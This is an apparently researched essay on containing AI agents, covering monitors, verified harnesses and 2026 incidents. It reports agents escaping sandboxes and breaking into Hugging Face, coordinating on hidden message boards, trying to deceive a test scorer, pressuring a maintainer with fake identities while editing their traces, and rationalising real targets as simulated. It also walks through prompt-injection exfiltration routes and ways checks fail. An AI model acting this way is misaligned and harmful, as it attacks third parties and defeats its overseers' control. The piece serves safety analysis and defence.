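Suppose the process record shows that an agent searched a laptop for files containing access keys. The agent may have hit a login error and looked for another way in, it may have followed instructions planted in the project's documentation, or the security team may have asked it to find keys that employees had left unsecured. The command, the process that started it and the files it opened could be identical in all three cases. CrowdStrike's (2026) announcement of Falcon Guardian, a product for monitoring agents, similarly describes agents' behaviour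 as "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity".

The user's request would separate the security team's search from the other two, and the text the agent had read might separate those from each other. A model's own aims can be harder to tell apart. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about what a model is aiming at, and let P_θ(D) be the probability of observing the behaviour D in some set of tests if θ is true. If

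P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D that the tests could produce,

then no amount of evidence from those tests can favour one hypothesis over the other, although the two may predict very different behaviour elsewhere.

Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply perfectly when a prompt was clearly marked as an evaluation and to behave differently when an equivalent prompt lacked the marker. This shows that such models can exist, but not how common they are. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that behavioural tests remain useful for finding failures and measuring how a model behaves under the tested conditions.

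The formal result applies when two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, but in practice their predictions often differ. An agent whose only aim is to fix the login would have little reason to send the key to an address nobody mentioned, so sending it would be strong evidence of another aim. A check can also block an action without identifying the model's aim, if every plausible explanation for the action is bad or if the user would object whatever the reason.

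### How purpose gets into the rules

A monitor can enforce a rule against writing to the test folder without information about the agent's goal, but whoever writes the rule needs some idea of what the user wants. The rule makes sense when the job is to repair the login code, but it would block all the work if the job were to write more tests. Schneider cites the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program the minimum access needed for its task. Nobody can work out that minimum without knowing the task.

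Tether's rules also depend on the purpose of the task. Sistla and colleagues used the same policy for every task in their evaluation, but changed the files' initial sensitivity labels to suit each one. The software could follow a confidential inventory through any number of copies because someone had marked it confidential. Sistla and colleagues also left out what they call "purely semantic attacks", which break no rule about where data may flow. Loosening a test to hide a bug seems to fit this description, since the agent is allowed to write to the file and no secret data moves. They think no formal system could stop such attacks without also blocking useful work.

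According to VentureBeat's report on CrowdStrike, about a hundred agents at a Fortune 50 company were working together in Slack when one found a defect and another committed a fix without human approval. A complete log would show which agent did what, but not whether the company had meant to let agents hand work to each other in this way. The company has to decide what it wanted before anyone can call the commit a violation.

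CrowdStrike's own service also depends on such judgments. The company advertises that its analysts will "assess intent" for Falcon Guardian customers and separate legitimate agent behaviour from malicious activity. This sits awkwardly with the view of its technology chief, Zaitsev, that intent is unsolvable, though it doesn't quite contradict it. Zaitsev might reply that the analysts work from a reliable record of actions and need only be right most of the time. But he would then be conceding that fallible judgments about intent are worth paying for, as supporters of intent verification have been saying. The defensible part of his claim is that software can enforce some rules about actions with certainty once someone has chosen them.

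### Proving a harness safe for every output

*Containment Verification* proves that a harness follows its policy whatever the model outputs. The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represents the model as a procedure with no body that may return any value of type `Action`.

The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the harness's state before a step, a is the model's action, e is the resulting event at the boundary with the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. For example, if the model asks to read a file outside the project folder, the harness must produce an event with no outside effect.

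The proof first shows that a simple abstract model of the harness satisfies Π for every sequence of actions. It then shows that a detailed model of how the harness operates starts in a matching state, and that each of its steps, whatever the action, corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract model. By induction, the detailed model can never produce a forbidden event. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python for use.

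The harness in question was PocketFlow, a deliberately tiny framework with a four-part action type. The proof established three facts about its records:

- every file path read lies under the project folder;
- every tool called is on the approved list;
- the number of steps never exceeds the limit.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example workflows, in four runs altogether, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Each path through a workflow took at most 2.5 seconds to check.

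One of the accepted results was nearly worthless. A workflow read documents from an approved list, but the standard specification had a field for tool calls and none for documents. In one version, the language model left the tool-call field empty. Dafny then correctly proved that every recorded tool call was on the approved list, because there were none, but nothing restricted which documents the agent could read. The specification had also passed three automatic checks meant to catch bad specifications.

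Even with a good specification, an operator still has to trust a good deal:

| Part | What could go wrong despite the proof |
|---|---|
| The policy | It permits something the operator did not want |
| The link between recorded events and real effects | The agent can affect the outside world by another route |
| Dafny and the small program that passes in the model's actions | A bug makes the running code differ from the verified code |
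| Python, the operating system and the hardware | A fault lets the agent around the harness |

The specification also leaves out concurrency, timing and side channels, so Lampson's covert channels remain possible. It does not cover whether the agent's statements are true or its code is good. *Containment Verification* recommends a sandbox underneath to handle faults in the lower layers.

The guarantee is strongest when the list of actions is short and specific. *Containment Verification* warns that a harness with a general shell action "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". If the shell accepts any command, the proof can establish only that the agent does no more than a shell can do. If the harness first checks the command's text, the proof can establish that every command passed the check, but by Rice's theorem no such check can always determine what a command will do.

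Removing the shell would not solve this for the agent that fixes the test. Even if its harness only let it read project files, edit them and run the tests, the agent could still run arbitrary code by adding it to the code that the tests run. The proof about the harness would still be valid, but it would not cover everything the agent can do.

The rules cover the test run only if they apply to system calls, as Tether's do. Sistla and colleagues used Lean, another language for checked proofs, to prove properties of their policy engine, such as that no later rule can override a required one. They tested Tether's translation of system calls into actions with randomly generated chains of file operations, but did not prove it correct. They also assume that the Linux kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy work correctly.

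## How containment fails: permitted access, misconfiguration and breach

Tether's guarantees hold only while the kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy work as intended. In 2026 several AI companies and a government testing body published accounts of agents that did harm, or tried to, despite being contained. In some cases the enforcing software failed, while in others it worked exactly as its operator had configured it.

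An agent can do harm through access it was permitted, while the boundary works as configured. A misconfiguration is a gap between the boundary the operator believes is there and the one that exists. In a breach, the agent's code gets past a boundary that was in place, usually by exploiting a flaw in the software that enforces it or in a service next to it. An operator who confuses these three failures will fix the wrong thing, for instance by installing a stronger virtual machine when the problem is the list of approved websites.

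### Harm through permitted access

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, and no software flaw was involved. A task-consistency check can catch planted instructions when they arrive in a web page or a file, as they normally do. Here the attacker's text was the user's own message, so there was no mismatch with the user's request for the check to detect. Anthropic writes that in such a case "there's nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch".

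A checker with a rule like auto mode's hard deny on sending secrets outside could also have blocked the theft, so Anthropic's conclusion that only the environment could have stopped it is slightly too strong. But the checker would have had to pick out the harmful step from a lot of ordinary set-up work, whereas a file rule only has to match a location on the disk. Few coding tasks need the cloud key, so blocking access to it would rarely interfere with the work.

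The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise because agents with permission to read a chat channel can act on instructions posted there. Staff shared the prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a distinctive string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

A second case involved Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine allowed traffic to Anthropic's API because the product cannot work without it. An outsider showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote in May 2026. The proxy had found the destination on its list of approved addresses and let the upload through.

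Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now calls each entry a "capability grant", and a little notation shows why. Let d₁ to dₙ be the approved domains, and let F(d) be everything a client can do at domain d, using any account there. What the agent can do over the network is then

```
F(d₁) ∪ F(d₂) ∪ … ∪ F(dₙ)
```

The operator chooses the domains, but the owner of each domain decides what F(d) contains. Cowork needed Anthropic's address to query the model. The same address also offered file storage and served every other customer, including the attacker. A rule based only on the domain cannot distinguish between these uses.

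F(d) can also grow after the operator has approved the domain. Anthropic warns that a tool hosted on someone else's server can change its behaviour at any time, so a decision made at installation may no longer be sound. A local tool is easier to keep unchanged, because the operator can read its code and stay on one version.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by making the rule more specific. A new proxy inside the virtual machine passes requests to Anthropic's interface only if they carry the token issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy had to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from other customers'. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives a similar example, an agent for gym reservations whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI wants every permission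 to specify the person the agent acts for, the action, the resource and the conditions, and to narrow each time one agent delegates to another.

That advice is sound where the operator controls the service or understands it well. Anthropic could write its new rule because it owned the service. The developer with the failing test might allow a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library, but the same site also accepts uploads to other people's projects. A rule that allows downloads but blocks uploads has to match how the site works and be updated when the site changes.

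An intent checker has more evidence in the Cowork case than in the phishing exercise. Unless the user has asked for an upload, the checker can notice that the upload doesn't match the request, without reading the planted file. But it has to act before the upload, because afterwards, Anthropic notes, the log of such a theft contains only a successful, authorised request.

### Internet access granted on purpose

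The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more troubling example in its own work. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 exercise that compared two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do.

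In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

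Such behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures are a poor guide to how often an agent would start it by itself. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. The runs also influenced each other, since one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

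No agent escaped the sandbox or tried to. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to faulty prompts, which in some runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. It adds that this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

Tighter network controls would have prevented most of this. AISI already used detailed controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. But a list of approved sites might not have been enough, since the agents acted largely on GitHub, which also hosts many of the tools a tester would want to download. The controls would have had to allow reading from GitHub while blocking accounts, messages and proposed changes.

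A monitor that compared the actions with the task description should also have caught the problem, because an exercise against a simulated network doesn't require deceiving a stranger. AISI had no such monitor. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began, because data was leaving through an anonymity network, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI says that several attempts failed only because a person was alert. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It is now building monitors that can block an action during a run.

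### Boundaries that were missing or late

In its first review of 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic found three incidents across six runs in which Claude attacked real organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the internet connected.

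The operator already wanted the right boundary, so the remedy is to check that it exists. A program can try to reach an outside address before each run and cancel the run if it succeeds, which requires no judgment about the model. A system that judges intent could have made the same mistake as the operator. If its instructions had also described every reachable system as part of the exercise, an attack on a real company would have looked like the assigned task.

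A boundary can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code. In all three, the program acted on material from a newly opened project before asking the user whether to trust it. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for the answer. A task-consistency check would not have helped, because the model had not yet proposed an action to check.

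Containment needs to be checked repeatedly. OpenAI observes that gaps often appear when people make several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or change a system without realising that it matters for security. It is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems and test whether the most important rules still hold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a software flaw and write a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards, in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. An internal service supplied the agents with software packages, and many of the agents used the same credential to reach it.

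The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage.

The trouble had started two months earlier. OpenAI's account gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving each other messages in the package service, then reached the internet through it | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
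| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | Responders traced an alert to the ExploitGym test; on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the compromise, rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential and resumed hacking tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in public | Did not detect the activity |
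| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
| 16–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public notice, connected it to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and limited internal data. OpenAI says they took less than 13 hours to get from the first command on one server to administrative access across several groups of machines. The activity did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

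*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents cooperated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined quickly.

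The agents also divided up the work. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it worked. Testing a boundary against one agent at a time may therefore overestimate its strength.

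Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for other routes. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as a search for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues find that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds.

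The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how the company responded, so OpenAI is the main source on the missed warnings. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' text, but they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

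### What would have stopped the agents

OpenAI had three chances to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. On 27 June, responders correctly connected the alert to both the test and the message board. On 5 July, they repaired the package service, but the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

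Rebuilding the service removed the agents' accounts but did not undo what the model had learned. Closing the hole and removing the intruder is usually enough after an ordinary break-in, but here the intruder was a model that OpenAI was still training. The research agents that set up the second message board had trained while the first one existed. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing of computer systems had increased over part of that model's training because such probing sometimes earned a reward.

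Tighter boundaries would have helped at several points. Giving each sandbox its own credential and copy of the packages would have made it harder for the agents to find each other. A stronger barrier between the package service and the internet would have made a flaw in the service less useful. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them. An alert about the blocked attempt might have brought in a person.

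The early messages on the board, in May, required only permitted access. The agents had a valid credential for the package service and used it to write notes where other agents could read them. Agents later used what they had shared there to break through the boundary.

Judging the agents' purpose would also have helped, and it would have been easier than in the phishing exercise because their actions clearly departed from the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But on 27 June people already had the relevant facts. They needed a rule requiring them to stop the test, which a better monitor would not have provided.

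OpenAI made its first changes on 20 July. It blocked ExploitGym from running, required every workload in that research environment to run in a small virtual machine, and at first denied those workloads all outgoing network access. It later removed the package service from the environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

The longer programme places two separate layers of network control around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, so that a single flaw should not open a path to the internet. OpenAI is also extending monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If the people on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on software to end a test when nobody responds, and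 it intends to define who has authority to stop one. These last measures address the decision of 27 June more directly than any new sandbox would.

### Neglected basics or a losing battle

Security practitioners and AI safety researchers drew different lessons from the incident. Kapoor and Narayanan report that practitioners mostly blame companies for skipping basic precautions and do not think AI has reached a new milestone in hacking. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes a freely available model from 2025 could have managed the same kind of escape with suitable software around it. Ptacek wrote that the escape is surprising only because people assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes than it does.

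Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says he is "mostly trying to referee arguments made by others", but he severely criticises OpenAI's conduct in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He writes that the team did nothing after the observation in May and acted in July only after the agents' traffic had crashed the service. Even then, by his account, the team rebuilt the machine without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The shared credential and the decision to keep the test running also support the practitioners, since none of these failings required an unusually capable opponent.

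Their account is less convincing about previously unknown flaws. The agents discovered new flaws in the package service, and after OpenAI closed the first route, they found another within days. Quick patching can't protect against a flaw before someone reports it. The old principles of separating credentials and networks still limit what an attacker gains from each new flaw, but an operator who follows them must expect individual barriers to fail.

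Trail of Bits, a security company, tested whether GPT 5.6-Cyber, a hacking-oriented model, could escape from a virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with such skills, because the machine contains too much software to attack, down to the code that runs a display. Schneier, a well-known security writer, also says that using a virtual machine to contain an agent "won't work".

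This finding is a problem for anyone who assumes a virtual machine is enough to contain an agent. If the display adds a way in, an operator can remove the display, and small hypervisors such as Firecracker already emulate few devices. The finding is therefore evidence against full-featured standard products more than against isolation itself.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, safety researchers think the incidents reveal a failure of alignment, and that the problem will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Cotra's description of a "losing battle" fits this position, and an event in September gives her argument some support. Green reports that OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used a gap in the network controls to reach an outside chatbot, even though the company had spent two months strengthening its boundaries. However, OpenAI caught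 the agent and stopped the training, which it had failed to do in June.

Alignment and instructions also affect how often agents attack a boundary. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym with the Codex product's standing instructions and harness. This could reduce their tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level, with no change to the sandbox. As a rough illustration, the same reduction among the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have left about seven, and it took only one to start the message board.

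Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two groups. They agree with practitioners on responsibility and want policymakers to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. They do not think thirty-year-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents, but they are cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, control can keep pace. They particularly emphasise standards for how companies organise themselves, which fits an incident where several employees had the evidence and nobody stopped the test.

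They are optimistic partly because, they argue, the behaviour of these agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. That is true so far, but it depended on who happened to notice. AISI discovered its incident three days after the activity began. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic found its cases, the earliest from April, only by going back over old logs. In each case, an agent that hid its traces better could have gone unnoticed for longer.

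In a passage that Willison quotes, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package store, and that these changed what the recipients did. He calls a payload that hijacks an agent, and an agent that passes it on, "the two halves of a worm", a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. Personal agents with nothing else in common could pass on such a payload through email, Slack or shared documents. Green adds that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on planted instructions that copy themselves, though nobody has found such an attack in the wild.

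If he is right, an operator can keep every agent inside its sandbox and still lose control of the group. Blocking all contact between agents would close this path, but it would also prevent most office agents from doing their work, since they exist to read and write messages. Anthropic's staff had the same worry when they remembered that agents were reading their Slack thread. Judging an agent's purpose seems more useful here than strengthening the sandbox, because the message travels through permitted access and the sign of an attack is that the recipient stops doing its own task.

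Such checks can also fail. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Willison agrees with Rehberger that anyone who might attract an attacker should run agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no accessible credentials. Willison's rule is to assume that an agent's command can do anything its process has permission to do.

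### What agents can break into now

The models involved in July are no longer the most capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. In April a model became the first to complete an earlier simulation, which was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, never succeeded.

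*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the product to break into a real company. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre still responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

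Zero Energy tests an attack on a network rather than an escape from a sandbox, but a sandbox usually sits inside a company's network. An agent that escapes the sandbox then faces something like Zero Energy, and the results suggest that ordinary hardening would not hold it for long if nobody were watching. They make a good case for the independent layers that OpenAI is building, and a better one for alerts that bring in people during an attack, since the tests included no defenders.

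More skilled models can be less restrained in some respects. In September, AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the sources other people get their software from more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An operator therefore can't count on a newer model to leave weak boundaries alone.

These tests matter most to organisations that set agents to hacking tasks with the safeguards off, as AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all did. The developer with the failing test is using a public model with its safeguards on, for a task that gives the agent little reason to attack anything. A readable credential file or an approved site that accepts uploads is more likely to cause that developer a loss than an attack on the hypervisor is.

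## How far evidence about a model's intent can be trusted

In Anthropic's incidents, a misunderstanding left the internet connected, but that does not explain why Claude went on to attack real companies. Anthropic gave two different explanations for the attacks within six weeks. A system that allows or blocks actions according to a model's intent also has to determine why the model is acting, usually in seconds.

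### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was Claude's chain of thought, which regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. A few days later, AISI was more cautious about its own incident. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was not yet sure when the agent understood its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

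Anthropic withdrew its explanation on 9 September. It now thinks that, in its hurry to disclose the incidents, it should have avoided making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the same hurry, it had also undercounted the incidents. Its July search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's system after trying to abandon its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

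The September assessment identifies biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Neither fault requires the model to be lying. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to hide what the models had done, so it is not accusing them of scheming. But it doubts whether Mythos 5 acted because of the belief it professed.

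### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Mythos 5's task was a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The model reached the real internet by its 30th action. By the 70th, it had decided to publish a malicious software package that it expected the target to install, and it took more than 1,300 further actions to get the package published. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of them leaked a credential, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

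At action 81, the model wrote that a check it had run into "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that uploading to the real library would be a real attack and not okay. It then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated, and continued.

To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident without the preceding transcript and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies attributed 79% of the outputs to real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only three cases, which Anthropic puts at 1% of actions. In its reasoning, the model attributed the output to the simulation in 72% of actions and did not address the question in 27%.

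The model was therefore able to interpret the evidence, but something in its context changed how it did so. The size of the gap should be treated with caution, because researchers asked the copies a direct question, while the original model was working on a task and often had no reason to comment. The operator had also falsely told the original model that there was no internet access, which would lead even a careful model to discount some signs. Anthropic accepted in August that the set-up had contributed to the models' behaviour. But a false statement at the start does little to excuse over a thousand actions, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

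The internal research model tested whether it was in a simulation and wrongly concluded that it was. Copies of the model attributed 66% of its observations to a real system, compared with 31% in its own reasoning at the time. When Anthropic replayed this reasoning, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it at least partly admitted its bias whenever researchers pointed it out.

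Researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the malicious package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though the model had been collecting more evidence that the internet was real.

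The harness twice replaced the transcript with a summary to save space, as harnesses usually do on long tasks. After the second summary, the share of answers that acknowledged real effects jumped to about 40%. The facts of the situation had not changed, so this result makes it harder to treat the answers as reports of a settled belief.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when asked for a private note that operators would not read (27% of replies, compared with 13% otherwise). It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%, compared with 17%), but Anthropic considers this only weak evidence of rationalisation.

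When the model conceded some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When researchers asked why it was proceeding, it called the estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

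Anthropic argues that when two of a model's answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of its beliefs. The model may also have had no stable belief to report. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its account of itself.

### What changed its behaviour

To test the July account, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 on edited transcripts from two early points: action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the package. Some edits made the systems look more clearly real, for example by including genuine certificate information, and others made them look more clearly simulated. The model then took five turns.

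At action 67, evidence that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which the model noted that possibility from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, whichever evidence it had received. At action 58, it did so between 74% and 89% of the time in every condition. In one rerun, the model wrote that the software library looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

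This is the best evidence against the July account, but its weakness is that a model can mention that a system might be real without concluding that it is. When researchers asked at the end of each rerun whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, 10% of answers said yes with no added evidence and 17% did with evidence of reality, and the margins of error overlapped. A defender of the July account could therefore say that the edits didn't change the model's mind.

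An additional experiment partly supports that reply. Anthropic inserted one line into a tool's output stating outright that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it. So it mattered to Mythos 5 whether the target was real, but a strong likelihood that it was real was not enough to stop it. That fits recklessness better than an innocent mistake or a plan to deceive.

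Anthropic tested whether the model was continuing mainly because it had already started. Researchers inserted a user message close to its harmful actions, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing in the context, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. It never stopped in replays without the message.

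None of the four original prompts stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks its testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The reminder experiment suggests that such an instruction may become much less effective if it appears only at the start of a long task. A harness could repeat it before every action, but even a fresh reminder failed in one replay out of ten.

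Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a similar gap between words and actions. They were investigating AISI's own incident, in which the model tried to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code. They edited the harness's summary of earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either asked the model about the situation or let it continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions.

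After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When the investigators also added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. They point out that scope instructions would normally come in the system prompt or from the user.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence stopped the upload. The position of the text probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's sentence was in the most recent tool output, whereas the additions to the summary had to keep working for up to 50 turns, and the reminder experiment shows that such text can lose its effect quickly. The two teams also studied different attacks.

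Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since this pattern was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real. Anthropic's researchers had the same difficulty with wording, so a percentage from either set of questions describes a model's answers to those questions and shouldn't be taken as a measure of its beliefs.

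The chain of thought often contained nothing about harm. Explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in 11 to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

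### Reasons that held up better, and signs inside the model

Evidence about intent was more useful for Claude Opus 4.7, which mistook a real company for part of its exercise. When asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time, and it claimed to have permission to access the system 75% of the time. If those answers were sincere, proof that the model lacked permission should have made a difference, but more proof that the company was real should not have.

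In Anthropic's unmodified reruns, the model acted against the real system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the system without changing anything. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The model therefore seems to have acted on the reason it gave, but the reason was poor. When researchers asked who exactly had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

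The internal research model responded to a different change, an added instruction from Anthropic saying that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In every rerun with this instruction, the model gave up within four turns of its target going offline. An operator who offers this way out may prevent an attack without finding out what the model believed. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 had tried to stop but couldn't because of an error in Anthropic's harness.

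Examining the models' internals added little certainty. Anthropic's tool that translates activations into ordinary language produced a sign that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called it simulated. The tool that scores single words found uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in such passages, slightly more than the 8.2% in comparison passages. The first tool also gave a stable description of the model as rationalising in 4% of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic notes that the tool may only have been describing the text in those answers, since a model arguing that its situation is simulated is, in a sense, building a justification.

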